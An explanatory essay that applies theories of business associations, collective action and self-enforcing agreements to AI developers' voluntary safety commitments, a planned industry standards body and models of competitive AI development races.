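# Industry associations, their influence on governments, and voluntary AI safety commitments

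## What industry associations do and how AI developers are organised

An industry association represents its member firms, often competitors, in dealings with government or sets rules among them. In September 2026, the leading AI developers disagreed publicly about how much they needed such coordination. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that AI companies could make their own models safe without waiting for an industry-wide agreement (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

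ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) explains that Zuckerberg was replying to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. He was not replying to the plan for a standards body, but both proposals raise the older question of what competing firms gain by acting together and what a government gains by dealing with them as a group. All four companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

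Schmitter and Streeck (1981), in *The Organization of Business Interests*, drew up a research design for comparing business associations across Western Europe, and first had to define them. They required an association to have a constitution, a permanent staff, a budget and a defined membership, and to specialise in putting business interests forward. This excludes social clubs and informal understandings, such as following a leading firm's prices. It also excludes a single company's government-relations department, even when the department argues for the whole industry. The last exclusion matters because a large firm can always lobby alone, and Streeck and Hassel (2002), in *Interest group organization*, note that big firms find it easier to do so.

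### Two jobs that pull apart

An industry association represents its members to government and coordinates what they do. A bakers' association, for example, might ask a ministry to drop a tax on flour and help its members agree on a common label for allergens.

Schmitter and Streeck explained the strain between these jobs by an association's need to satisfy both its members and officials. Firms and officials can always deal with each other directly, so an association survives only if it offers both sides something better. Schmitter and Streeck used "logic of membership" for the need to give members enough that they keep paying, and "logic of influence" for the need to give officials enough that they grant access, recognition or concessions. Their starting hypothesis was that the structure of any association is a compromise between the two.

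Members want an industry association to serve their own interests. According to Streeck and Hassel, this is easiest when the members are few and alike, because the association can then ask for nearly exactly what each of them wants. Each new kind of member requires more compromise, and firms have less reason to contribute when the association's requests no longer reflect what they want.

Officials tend to prefer the watered-down position an association presents. An association that speaks for most of an industry has already settled many of its members' disagreements, so a ministry doesn't have to negotiate with each faction. The association can also moderate its demands in exchange for a concession. For example, the White House reportedly told the three companies involved in the AI developers' standards body to find industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet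 Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

Officials also want an association to make sure its members comply with whatever it has agreed, because a joint position is worth little if the firms go on as before. Schmitter and Streeck described this as a sale, in which the association provides compliance in return for some good that only the state can grant, such as the power to license or certify firms in its trade. The two logics conflict here because the association has to discipline the firms that pay for it. A firm that dislikes the discipline can resign, which reduces the compliance the association can offer the state.

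Streeck and Hassel describe several ways governments can make leaving an association less attractive. A government may recognise one association as the sole representative of an industry, or extend the association's agreements to firms that never joined, which gives those firms a strong reason to join and have a say. It may even make membership compulsory, as Austria does with its Business Chamber. An association with this support risks drifting too far from its members and becoming an arm of the government.

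Associations do more than represent and discipline their members. Schmitter and Streeck distinguished four activities and considered what an association would resemble if it did only one of them.

| Activity | What the association offers | What it resembles if it does nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Participation for members | Fellowship and agreement on shared goals | A club |
| Representation of members | Pressure on government for benefits open to all | A social movement |
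| Services to members | Goods that only members receive | A business firm |
| Control over members | Compliance, in exchange for privileges from the state | A private government |

They expected that a voluntary association would need something of all four to survive, though this was a hypothesis in a research plan. They saw obstacles to control in particular. Businesspeople may refuse to let an association govern their conduct even when doing so would benefit them in the long run, and a liberal state may have constitutional reservations about giving authority to a private body.

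### Three meanings of leverage

Influence over government can mean having access to officials, changing a decision, or being trusted to regulate in the state's place. An industry may have one of these kinds of influence without the others.

Access means getting a hearing, such as a meeting with a minister or a seat on an advisory committee. Changing a decision is worth more to the firms, but it is much harder to establish that an association has done so, since a government that does what the association asked may have intended to do it anyway. Trust to regulate goes furthest, because officials let the association write and enforce rules that they would otherwise have to write and enforce themselves.

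Streeck and Hassel argue that a government might hand rule-making to an association partly for the sake of legitimacy. In a contested field such as wages, a rule that the affected parties negotiated may command more respect than one that a ministry imposed, and the association takes the blame if the rule turns out badly. Governments have also largely left technical standards in telecommunications to associations of producers, because the detail is often more than public authorities can handle. In 2002, Streeck and Hassel thought the same was true of emerging technologies such as the internet. A voluntary association also often has more influence over its members than a public agency does, so rules applied through it may work better in practice.

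When firms regulate themselves, it is often because government may impose rules if they don't. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, list self-governance that aims to deter or shape public regulation as a regular activity of business groups.

A split in an industry probably weakens some of the three kinds of leverage more than others. An official can still learn something useful from meeting half of an industry. But letting that half set the rules makes sense only if the rules will cover the firms whose conduct matters most, and one large producer that stays out may be enough to undermine them.

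### Free riders, dissenters and partial members

Firms stay outside an association for different reasons. Some are free riders, meaning they want what the association seeks but leave others to pay for it. For example, if a shopkeepers' association pays for winter lights that draw customers to the whole street, a bookseller who benefits from the extra trade but pays nothing is a free rider.

The bookseller can benefit from the lights without contributing because nobody can switch them off for one shop. Streeck and Hassel explain that most of what an association achieves is shared in the same way. A lower tax or a lighter rule benefits every firm in the trade, whether or not the firm helped to win it. Each firm therefore has a reason not to contribute, especially in a large group, where one contribution makes little difference. As a result, the firms may fail to get something they all want.

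The usual remedy is a selective benefit, which only members receive, such as information, services or a seat on a committee. The shopkeepers' association might negotiate cheap insurance for its members, and the bookseller might join for the insurance alone. The economist Mancur Olson, on whom Streeck and Hassel draw, argued that interest groups typically use such inducements, or compulsion, to align individual and collective interests. Schmitter and Streeck pointed out that an ordinary insurer may be able to undercut the association on the same policy, because it doesn't have to pay for representing anybody.

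Cheap insurance will not persuade a dissenting outsider to join, because such a firm stays out in opposition to what the association seeks. If the association campaigns to close the street to cars, the furniture shop whose customers take sofas home in vans would be harmed by the closure, and may well argue against it to the council. A free rider costs the association money but has no reason to contradict it in front of officials.

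Partial membership means joining a body or signing a code without accepting all its obligations. For example, a café might join its street's business association and take the insurance but decline to keep the agreed closing time. The café still counts as a member, so a membership list can overstate how much conduct an association governs.

Real firms are harder to classify than the shops in the example. Zuckerberg argued that competition and legal liability already give AI companies enough reason to act individually on safety, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). As evidence, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent by several months for safety and security work without asking rivals to wait. Taken at face value, his argument makes Meta an outsider that disagrees with a coordinated slowdown. But a company that merely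 hoped to keep moving while its rivals slowed down could give the same reasons, so stated motives alone do not show which description fits Meta. Mathur notes that Zuckerberg did support part of Amodei's proposal, the use of independent evaluators.

The size of the absent firm matters too. Egerod and colleagues assembled data on 2,532 American business associations and found that they typically charge dues in tiers, so many rely on a few firms for a large share of their resources. Losing one of those firms can therefore greatly reduce an association's resources.

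### Four kinds of body or instrument

Firms in one industry rarely all belong to a single association. Streeck and Hassel cite 1980s research that found more than 16 business associations for every trade union in 56 sectors across nine countries. They attribute this fragmentation to firms competing and doing business with one another. AI developers likewise work through several channels at once, which fall into four kinds.

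General technology trade associations represent software, hardware and internet companies, including AI developers, and lobby on AI as well as subjects such as tax, trade and privacy. Their broad membership helps them influence governments, but when AI developers disagree on a question, the associations have to find a position that many other companies can also accept.

The Frontier Model Forum is a much narrower body, a non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by its members' fees. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists its tasks as identifying best practices, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and sharing information. It also states that the Forum does no lobbying, so the Forum's work is almost entirely coordination. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* limits membership to firms able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. These firms must also publish guidelines for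 evaluating and reducing the risks, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law requires firms to make. By signing the same pledge, several firms can coordinate their conduct without founding an association with its own staff and budget. Examples include the White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies and the US president signed on 29 September 2026, and the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which ten AI companies joined six governments. The companies' promises included permitting some independent testing of their models and shutting systems down when they go wrong, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce this.

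A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without backing in law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by early 2027. How it would enforce its standards was still an open question in late September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

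A company can use one of these channels without using another. Meta belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in mid-2025, but neither it nor Google, one of the three companies behind SAFA, had signed the Paris call when Canada announced its own signature.

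## Models of why a firm joins, stays out or joins in part

The bookseller who enjoys the street's lights without paying for them illustrates an argument in Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson used the term "collective good" for benefits like these lights, which nobody can feasibly withhold from people who don't pay.

Olson compared lobbying for a collective good with the behaviour of firms in a competitive market. The firms would all like a higher price, and could get one if they all cut their output, but each does better by leaving the cuts to the others. A firm that won't cut its output for the good of the industry has no better reason to give time and money to the industry's lobby. He argued that this is true of large groups even when every firm is convinced that the policy would benefit it.

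### When one firm pays for the rest

In a small group, a single firm may want the policy enough to pay for all of it. According to Olson, this happens when the firm's own gain exceeds the total cost. For example, a firm that receives 40 per cent of an industry's gain will pay alone if the cost is less than that 40 per cent.

Suppose a policy is worth 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 to firms A, B, C, D and E, or 100 in total. If winning it costs 30, firm A gains 10 even if it pays the full cost. If it costs 50, no firm would pay alone, but A and B could share the cost, for instance by paying 30 and 20.

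| Firm | Value of the policy | Net gain if A pays the full cost of 30 | Net gain if A pays 30 and B pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When A pays alone, it ends up no better off than D, which values the policy only a quarter as much. Olson called this a tendency toward "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word. A could threaten to stop paying unless the others contribute, but they have little reason to believe it, because A would lose the most if the policy failed.

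The industry is also likely to get less than it wants. Suppose that spending another 30 on lobbying would raise the policy's value to every firm by half. The five firms together would gain 50, but A would gain only 20, so it wouldn't spend the extra 30. Olson showed that voluntary contributions reach the best level for the group only if the firms share each additional cost in proportion to what they gain from the additional spending.

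At a cost of 50, the outcome is hard to predict. A and C also gain enough between them to cover the cost, so B may refuse to contribute in the hope that C will take its place. B, C and D gain enough to cover it without A. Each firm can therefore hope that others will pay, and if they all wait, nobody gets the policy. But in a group this small, a firm knows that the others will notice if it stops contributing and may stop too. Olson concluded that theory alone could not determine the outcome.

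He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay for the collective good alone, and "intermediate" if no member would but each one's contribution is large enough for the others to notice. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes, and they will not provide the good without some further incentive. The frontier developers are few enough to belong to one of the first two categories, so free riding alone need not stop them from lobbying together.

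Olson may also have overstated how often firms contribute nothing. Stigler (1974), in *Free Riders and Collective Action*, preferred the term "cheap rider" and argued that many firms have substantial reasons to take part because firms in an industry typically want different things. A firm that pays nothing therefore risks the association asking for a policy that doesn't suit it. In the example, E might pay a little to make sure that the association asks for a version of the policy that covers E's product.

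### A firm that would lose from the policy

Suppose a sixth firm, F, would lose 35 if the policy passed. The industry as a whole would still gain 65. But while E only withholds its dues, F is a dissenting outsider and has a reason to spend up to 35 to defeat the policy.

This can change what the other firms do. Suppose the policy costs 30 to win without opposition, and the supporters must match every unit F spends against it. If F spends 15, the cost rises to 45. A will no longer pay alone, so the policy depends on whether A can reach an agreement with another firm. F can therefore stop the policy by spending much less than its supporters stand to gain.

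The supporters could try to pay F to give up its opposition. If F expects to defeat the policy, it would want at least 35. The other five could afford that, because they would have 35 left after paying the original cost of 30. But a settlement with F would benefit all five, so each would again prefer that somebody else pay for it. They might instead exempt F or weaken the policy, if this doesn't remove most of what they wanted.

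Olson mostly left such disagreements aside. His main argument is about why firms fail to act even when they agree. He did mention that some producers might oppose a programme and make an association's task harder, and that a policy can be good for one group and bad for another.

The harm an absent firm does also depends on what the members are trying to achieve. A tax cut is what Olson called an "inclusive" collective good, because one more firm can enjoy it without taking much from the rest. An association seeking a tax cut welcomes every contributor but can manage without some of them. A higher price that firms achieve by restricting output is an "exclusive" collective good. A firm that stays out can expand and sell at the higher price, and the others lose every sale it gains. Agreements to restrict output often need every firm in the market, which lets a single holdout demand much of the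 gain in return for joining.

By this reasoning, AI developers that want the government to fund a testing institute could succeed even if some of their competitors did not join. A coordinated slowdown like the one Amodei proposed is more like a restriction on output, since a developer that carried on might take customers from those that waited. Olson made an exception for cases where the holdout's costs rise steeply as it expands. For example, a developer short of computing capacity could serve only a limited number of new customers.

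### Selective benefits and their limits

Olson used selective benefits to explain how large groups organise at all. On his account, the big economic lobbies are by-products of organisations that gain members for reasons other than lobbying. Some can compel people to join, as a trade union can in a workplace that employs only its members. Others sell services to their members and spend part of the proceeds on lobbying.

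The service has to be worth more to a firm than the combined cost of providing it and lobbying. For instance, if insurance costs an association 8 to provide and is worth 12 to a firm, the association can charge 11, spend 3 on lobbying and still leave the firm better off by 1. Since an ordinary insurer could charge less, the association needs an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

The American Medical Association gave doctors several reasons to join. Olson described how local medical societies helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits, partly because other members would testify for them. Doctors outside the societies had trouble finding such witnesses and paid more for insurance. The association also published a journal that 89 per cent of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Trade associations offered businesses statistics, technical advice, credit references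 on customers and help with collecting bills.

Olson's most useful evidence comes from the American Farm Bureau Federation, because its services changed over time. The federation grew out of county organisations that worked with government-funded agents who taught farmers better methods. The agents usually helped members first. By 1921, the federation had 466,000 members, but an agreement then limited how much the agents could do for it, and by 1933 it had only 163,000. In the same period, it helped pass laws that farmers liked. If farmers had joined for the lobbying, membership should have fallen less.

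Farm incomes also fell sharply in those years, which may explain some of the decline. A comparison between Illinois and neighbouring Iowa partly answers this objection, because farmers in both states lived through the same slump. The Illinois Farm Bureau built up insurance companies and cooperatives that reserved some of their benefits for its members. It had a tenth fewer members than the Iowa Farm Bureau in 1925 but twice as many by 1933.

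A firm that joins for the services may not support the association's politics. Olson thought this helped to explain why some lobbies take positions that many of their members dislike, because members who left would lose the services. Even firm F might buy the association's insurance and keep opposing the policy separately, if its dues didn't affect the policy's chances. A long membership list is therefore good evidence that the services are worth the price, but much weaker evidence that the members agree with the association's politics.

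Selective benefits also matter less when an industry has only a few large firms. Olson applied his by-product theory to latent groups, and argued that most industries were small enough to organise without such benefits. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. On this view, services matter more to a broad technology trade association than to a body like the Frontier Model Forum, whose members each have a large stake in what it does.

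Some associations can lobby for policies that benefit only their members. *Business Associations, Lobbying, and Welfare* (Larrain and Prüfer, 2014), a preliminary paper, models an association that can lobby either for more secure property rights, which help every firm, or for a transfer of tax revenue to its members alone. In the model, larger firms have more reason to join. The association lobbies for property rights when a large share of firms belong to it, and for the transfer when relatively few do, because each member then gets a bigger portion. Firms outside the association lose from the transfer rather than free ride, because the state would otherwise have spent the money on public goods for all firms.

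### Lobbying together or alone

Olson's argument is about whether a firm contributes to a common effort, but a large firm can also lobby for something that only it wants. Olson called such a firm a "group of one" and expected it to act in its own interest without difficulty. This leaves open when a firm that could lobby alone would choose an association instead.

*Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) models two domestic firms that make different products and can lobby for import tariffs. Each firm has a foreign rival that makes an identical product. If the domestic firm charged more than the rival's cost plus the tariff, the rival would take its customers, so a higher tariff lets the firm raise its price.

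The model has three stages:

1. One firm proposes an association, and the other accepts or refuses.
2. If they form an association, both firms contribute to it, and it asks the government for one common tariff on both products. If they don't, each firm asks for a tariff on its own product. The government cares about national welfare but also values what lobbyists do for it, such as drafting legislation. It therefore agrees to a harmful tariff if it gets enough lobbying in return.
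3. The firms set their prices and consumers decide what to buy.

A firm that lobbies alone gets a tariff on its own product and raises its price, but some customers then switch to the other domestic product. If the two products are close substitutes, the firm loses many customers and gains little from the tariff. A common tariff raises both prices, so customers have less reason to switch.

The association also has the weakness Olson identified. Each firm considers only its own profit when it decides what to contribute, though its money also helps the other firm. The common tariff is therefore lower than the one that would maximise their joint profit.

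Putting illustrative numbers into the model's equations shows how these two effects compare. Suppose the first unit of either product is worth 40 more to consumers than it costs to make, and the government values one unit of national welfare as much as three units of lobbying. The association then obtains a tariff of 5, however similar the products are. The tariff that the firms would obtain by lobbying separately does depend on similarity. Similarity here is the share of its lost sales that a firm that raised its price would regain if the other firm raised its price by the same amount.

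| Share of lost sales that would return | Tariff each firm obtains alone | Common tariff through an association | What the firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unrelated products) | 8 | 5 | Lobby alone |
| 50 per cent | 6.7 | 5 | Lobby alone |
| 75 per cent | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 85 per cent | 3.75 | 5 | Lobby together |

The model therefore predicts more joint lobbying in industries with similar products, which fits what Bombardini and Trebbi found in US lobbying records. The model also qualifies Olson's argument. Fierce competition gives firms a reason to free ride, but it can also make seeking a favour alone pointless.

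The effect of the number of firms is less clear. An earlier version of the paper, Bombardini and Trebbi's *Competition and Political Organization* (2009), allows for more than two. Adding firms makes free riding worse, because each gets a smaller share of the gain. But it also gives customers more alternatives when one firm raises its price, which makes an individual tariff less attractive. The second effect can outweigh the first if the products are similar enough and money spent through the association is less effective than money spent alone. Bombardini and Trebbi's estimates suggested that the association's money was more effective, so they presented this result mainly to show that Olson's reasoning can fail.

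How much of this applies to AI safety rules depends on whether its assumptions hold. One is that no new firms can enter the market, since entrants would compete away the tariff's benefits and leave no firm with a reason to lobby. That fits frontier developers fairly well in the short run, because training the most capable models is too expensive for most companies. It fits less well in the long run, since new developers may catch up.

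The two firms in the model are also identical, and both benefit from the common tariff. AI developers differ in size and in what they sell, and a safety rule can cost one much more than another. The model can explain why a firm would rather lobby alone for its own tariff, but it can't explain why a firm like F would want to block what the others asked for.

Another assumption is that the government can set a separate tariff for each product. Safety laws are usually more general, although a threshold based on computing power or revenue may in practice apply to only a few developers. Firms that want a general rule have less to gain from lobbying separately. Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence that joint lobbying by firms is mostly for general laws.

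The largest difference is that a tariff lets a firm charge more, whereas a safety rule usually adds to its costs. The nearest thing to an individual tariff is an exemption from the rule. If only one developer is exempt, it can undercut its competitors or release its models sooner, and it gains most when customers can easily switch to it. If every developer is exempt, competition may force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. So when developers seek relief from a costly rule, having similar products could make them more inclined to lobby alone, which is the opposite of what the model predicts for tariffs. The model's conclusion applies better to favours that raise demand for the whole industry, such as public funding for the use of AI.

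### Buying part of a membership

Partial membership appeals to a firm that wants an association's information and access but not its most costly obligation.

Suppose an association's services are worth 10 to each of two AI developers, and dues are 3. Members must wait for an outside evaluation before they release a new model. The delay would cost the first developer 12, so full membership would leave it worse off by 5 and it stays out. The delay would cost the second developer 5, so it gains 2 from full membership and joins.

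If the association lets developers join without accepting the delay, each developer gains 7 from partial membership. The first developer now joins, but the second switches from full to partial membership, because it gains 7 instead of 2. The association has one more member, but none of its members now waits for evaluations.

The association can avoid this by keeping some of its services for full members. If it reserves services worth 6, partial membership is worth 1, which is enough to attract the first developer but not enough to make the second give up full membership. If the association reserves less than 5, however, the second developer downgrades, and if it reserves more than 7, the first leaves. An association that doesn't know what the obligation costs each firm could easily reserve too much or too little.

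An association might take the risk because a partial member pays dues, may share useful information and makes the association look more representative to officials. The association may also hope that the firm will accept the remaining obligations later, when they cost it less or when its competitors have accepted them. Large firms are in a good position to ask for special terms. Olson noted that the US Chamber of Commerce had to sell special individual memberships to very large businesses, because their stake in national policy was big enough for them to contribute significant sums. These memberships were not exemptions from a rule, but the Chamber did adjust its terms for the firms whose money it needed most.

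A dissenting firm may also want partial membership because a committee seat lets it learn early what the other members intend to propose, and then argue for a weaker version. This could help the association if it leads to a compromise that the firm will stop opposing. But the firm may still lobby against the policy after the other members have weakened it.

How much harm partial membership does depends on which obligation the firm refuses. If the members only want to lobby for a tax cut, a firm that pays half the dues still helps them. If they have agreed to delay their releases, a partial member that doesn't wait can take their customers while still benefiting from the reputation of belonging. The firms that wait then have a reason to ask for the same exemption.

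## Models of voluntary commitments with some firms outside

A developer that agrees to wait for an outside evaluation before each release has to consider how many of its competitors will also wait. Economists first analysed this kind of decision in price-fixing cartels, and later in environmental agreements. In both cases they look for a self-enforcing coalition, which is a group of signatories that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so no court is needed to hold it together.

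*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and set the price. As in Olson's account of restricted output, outsiders earn more than members, which tempts members to leave. But in an industry with few firms, one departure noticeably lowers the price, including for the firm that left.

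In d'Aspremont and colleagues' worked example, a cartel of three is the only stable size in any industry of four or more firms. Suppose there are six firms and each would earn 100 without a cartel. Under the example's equations, each member of a cartel of three earns 106.7 and each outsider earns 113.8. A member that left would earn 105.8, and an outsider that joined would earn 112.5, so no firm gains by leaving or joining. They also proved that some stable cartel exists whenever the number of firms is finite. Their proof adds firms to the cartel one at a time until the next firm would rather stay out.

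### A pledge among six firms

The same reasoning applies to a safety pledge. Suppose six firms consider promising to have independent experts test their products before sale. Each firm that adopts the pledge pays 10 and gives each of the six firms, itself included, a benefit of 3, because safer products increase public trust in the whole industry. A firm acting alone would pay 10 for a benefit of 3, so it wouldn't adopt. A coalition whose members decide together will adopt if each member's benefit covers its cost, which takes at least four members.

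| Firms that adopt | Benefit to every firm | Net gain to each member | Net gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 18 | 8 | No outsiders |

With four signatories, each member gains 2 and each outsider gains 12. If a member left, the other three would lose by keeping the pledge, so they would abandon it and the firm that left would gain nothing. An outsider that joined as the fifth member would gain only 5. So four firms sign and two stay out.

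If all six firms signed the pledge, the industry would gain 48 in total instead of 32. But the pledge wouldn't last, because a firm that left would gain 15 instead of 8. As with Olson's intermediate groups, theory can't predict which four firms will sign, or whether any will.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties, which no third party can enforce, achieve little when many countries share the resource. The six-firm example suggests that this is because the number of signatories depends on the cost and benefit of each adoption rather than on the number of firms. If the industry had 60 firms, four would still sign, and every firm would get a benefit of 12, whereas a pledge by all 60 would leave each firm 170 better off. Frontier developers are few, so a self-enforcing coalition could include most of them.

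So far, outsiders have enjoyed the pledge's benefits without harming its members. Suppose instead that outsiders take business from members, and that each outsider raises every member's cost by 2. With one outsider, the five members each pay 12 for a benefit of 15, a gain of 3. With two outsiders, the four members would each pay 14 for a benefit of 12, so the pledge fails. Any two firms can therefore defeat the pledge by refusing to sign, whether they are free riders or dissenting outsiders.

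The members could try to make staying out less attractive. In the original version, a firm always does better by 7 outside than inside, provided the pledge survives either way. A selective benefit worth more than 7 would therefore bring every firm in. A government might provide one by buying only from signatories, for example. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Barrett considered trade restrictions as a way to do so, but warned that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

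### When government threatens to regulate

A regulatory threat gives firms another reason to sign. Suppose the original costs apply, but each firm expects to lose 2 if the pledge fails, such as from a one-in-five chance of a rule that would cost it 10. Three members are now enough, because each loses 1 by adopting and would lose 2 otherwise. The pledge therefore holds with three outsiders instead of two.

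The threat also removes the fourth firm's reason to sign. It would gain 2 by joining, but it gains 9 by staying out while the other three avert the rule. A stronger threat makes the coalition even smaller.

| Expected loss per firm if the pledge fails | Firms that sign | Benefit to every firm | Net gain to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | −7 |

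This happens because the government accepts any pledge that its members keep, however few they are. It could instead announce that it will regulate unless at least four firms sign. Three firms could then no longer prevent regulation, so they would drop the pledge if the fourth left. The fourth firm would then lose 2 by leaving, instead of gaining 2, so it stays.

A minimum of five is harder to sustain. If one of five members left, the other four would still gain by adopting, even if the rule were coming. The firm that left would gain 12 from their adoption and lose 2 to the rule, ending up with 10, compared with 5 as a member. It would stay only if the expected loss exceeded 7. A government that wants nearly every firm to sign therefore needs both a minimum membership and a serious threat.

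The rule also has to be one that firms dislike. A law that only required all six firms to adopt the pledge would leave each of them 8 better off, so they would not see it as a threat. One might expect firms that share the benefits of a common rule to ask for one, unless they think the government would write it badly or a rival would find it cheaper to follow.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces a threat if it misses a collective target. In their simplest example, two factories each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants to reduce the total from 20 to 16 and will tax emissions if the factories don't make the cut voluntarily. Under the tax, each factory would cut 2 units and earn a profit of 64. If one factory instead makes the whole 4-unit cut itself, it earns 84 and the other earns 100. The factory that makes the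 cut still earns more than it would under the tax, so one factory meets the target and the other free-rides.

Dawson and Segerson showed that this holds more generally. The only self-enforcing coalition that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. Free riding makes the reduction more expensive, because each further cut costs a factory more than the last. Before tax, the two factories earn 184 together when one makes the whole cut, but 192 when they share it. If the government wants total emissions of 12, it is also stable for both factories to do nothing and pay the tax, because neither gains by acting alone.

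The factories meet their target because one firm's cut can replace another's. In the six-firm pledge, nobody makes up for the firms that stay out, so each absence reduces the benefit. AI safety commitments are usually closer to the six-firm pledge, because a developer that tests its own model more carefully does not make a rival's untested model safer.

An earlier model by Segerson and Miceli (1998) leaves out free riding. A regulator bargains over pollution cuts with a single firm or a representative of the whole industry, and the outcome depends on how much the firm will concede. For example, a firm that faces a one-in-five chance of a rule costing 10 would accept an agreement that costs it up to 2 and reject one that costs more. A weak threat can therefore produce a weak promise even when every firm keeps it. An industry is closer to this model if an association can commit all its members,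 and closer to Dawson and Segerson's if it is divided.

Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, likewise note that an agreement by some firms can spare the whole industry a mandatory rule. Whether this is good for the public depends on which firms stay out. A 1997 European Environment Agency survey, which Dawson and Segerson quote, found a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations. The agency thought this might do little harm to the environment, though it could destabilise the agreements. Its view about environmental harm would not apply if the free rider were the industry's largest polluter.

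### One outsider at the frontier

Suppose one of the six firms makes a much more capable product than the others, and an accident with that product would do the most damage. Every firm gets a benefit of 8 if that firm adopts the pledge, and a benefit of 2 for each of the other five that adopts it. If all six adopt the pledge, every firm still gets a benefit of 18.

If the leading firm stays out, the other five provide a benefit of 10, which only just covers their costs. The leading firm and one other signatory would also provide 10, so losing the leader does as much harm as losing four other firms. If the leader also takes any business from the five signatories, their pledge fails even though five of the six firms support it.

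*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a different reason to look at which firms are outside a commitment. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the two teams.

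When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team could overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which has the same expected value. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it.

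Teams behind the second don't affect the leader's choice. Suppose the third team is 0.5 behind the leader. If a pledge bound only the second team to full safety, the leader could choose full safety too, however many teams further back stayed outside. Binding all of those teams but not the second would change nothing. The leader wouldn't need to sign, because in this model it wants to be as safe as it can be without losing.

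That last conclusion relies on the leader having as much to lose from a disaster as from any other mistake. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each developer considers only part of the risk it creates. In Gan's model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss.

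In Gan's main case, all three developers spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that served their joint interests would reduce it to 6 per cent. If one developer slows to the pace of that rule and the other two are free to respond, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule.

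The starting probability of 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as illustrative. If the probability starts at 25 per cent, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model is more useful for comparing one developer's restraint with a common rule than for estimating the danger.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In the model, if the accord led every developer to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, at the expense of customer services. The probability of catastrophe would fall to about 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also controlled their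 speed. Competition can therefore offset part of the benefit of a safety commitment even when every major developer has signed it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful about cooperation. They agree that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but they identify five factors that make it easier for the companies to cooperate:

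- trust that the others will cooperate
- large shared gains if everyone does
- small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't
- small gains for a company that takes advantage of the others' cooperation
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

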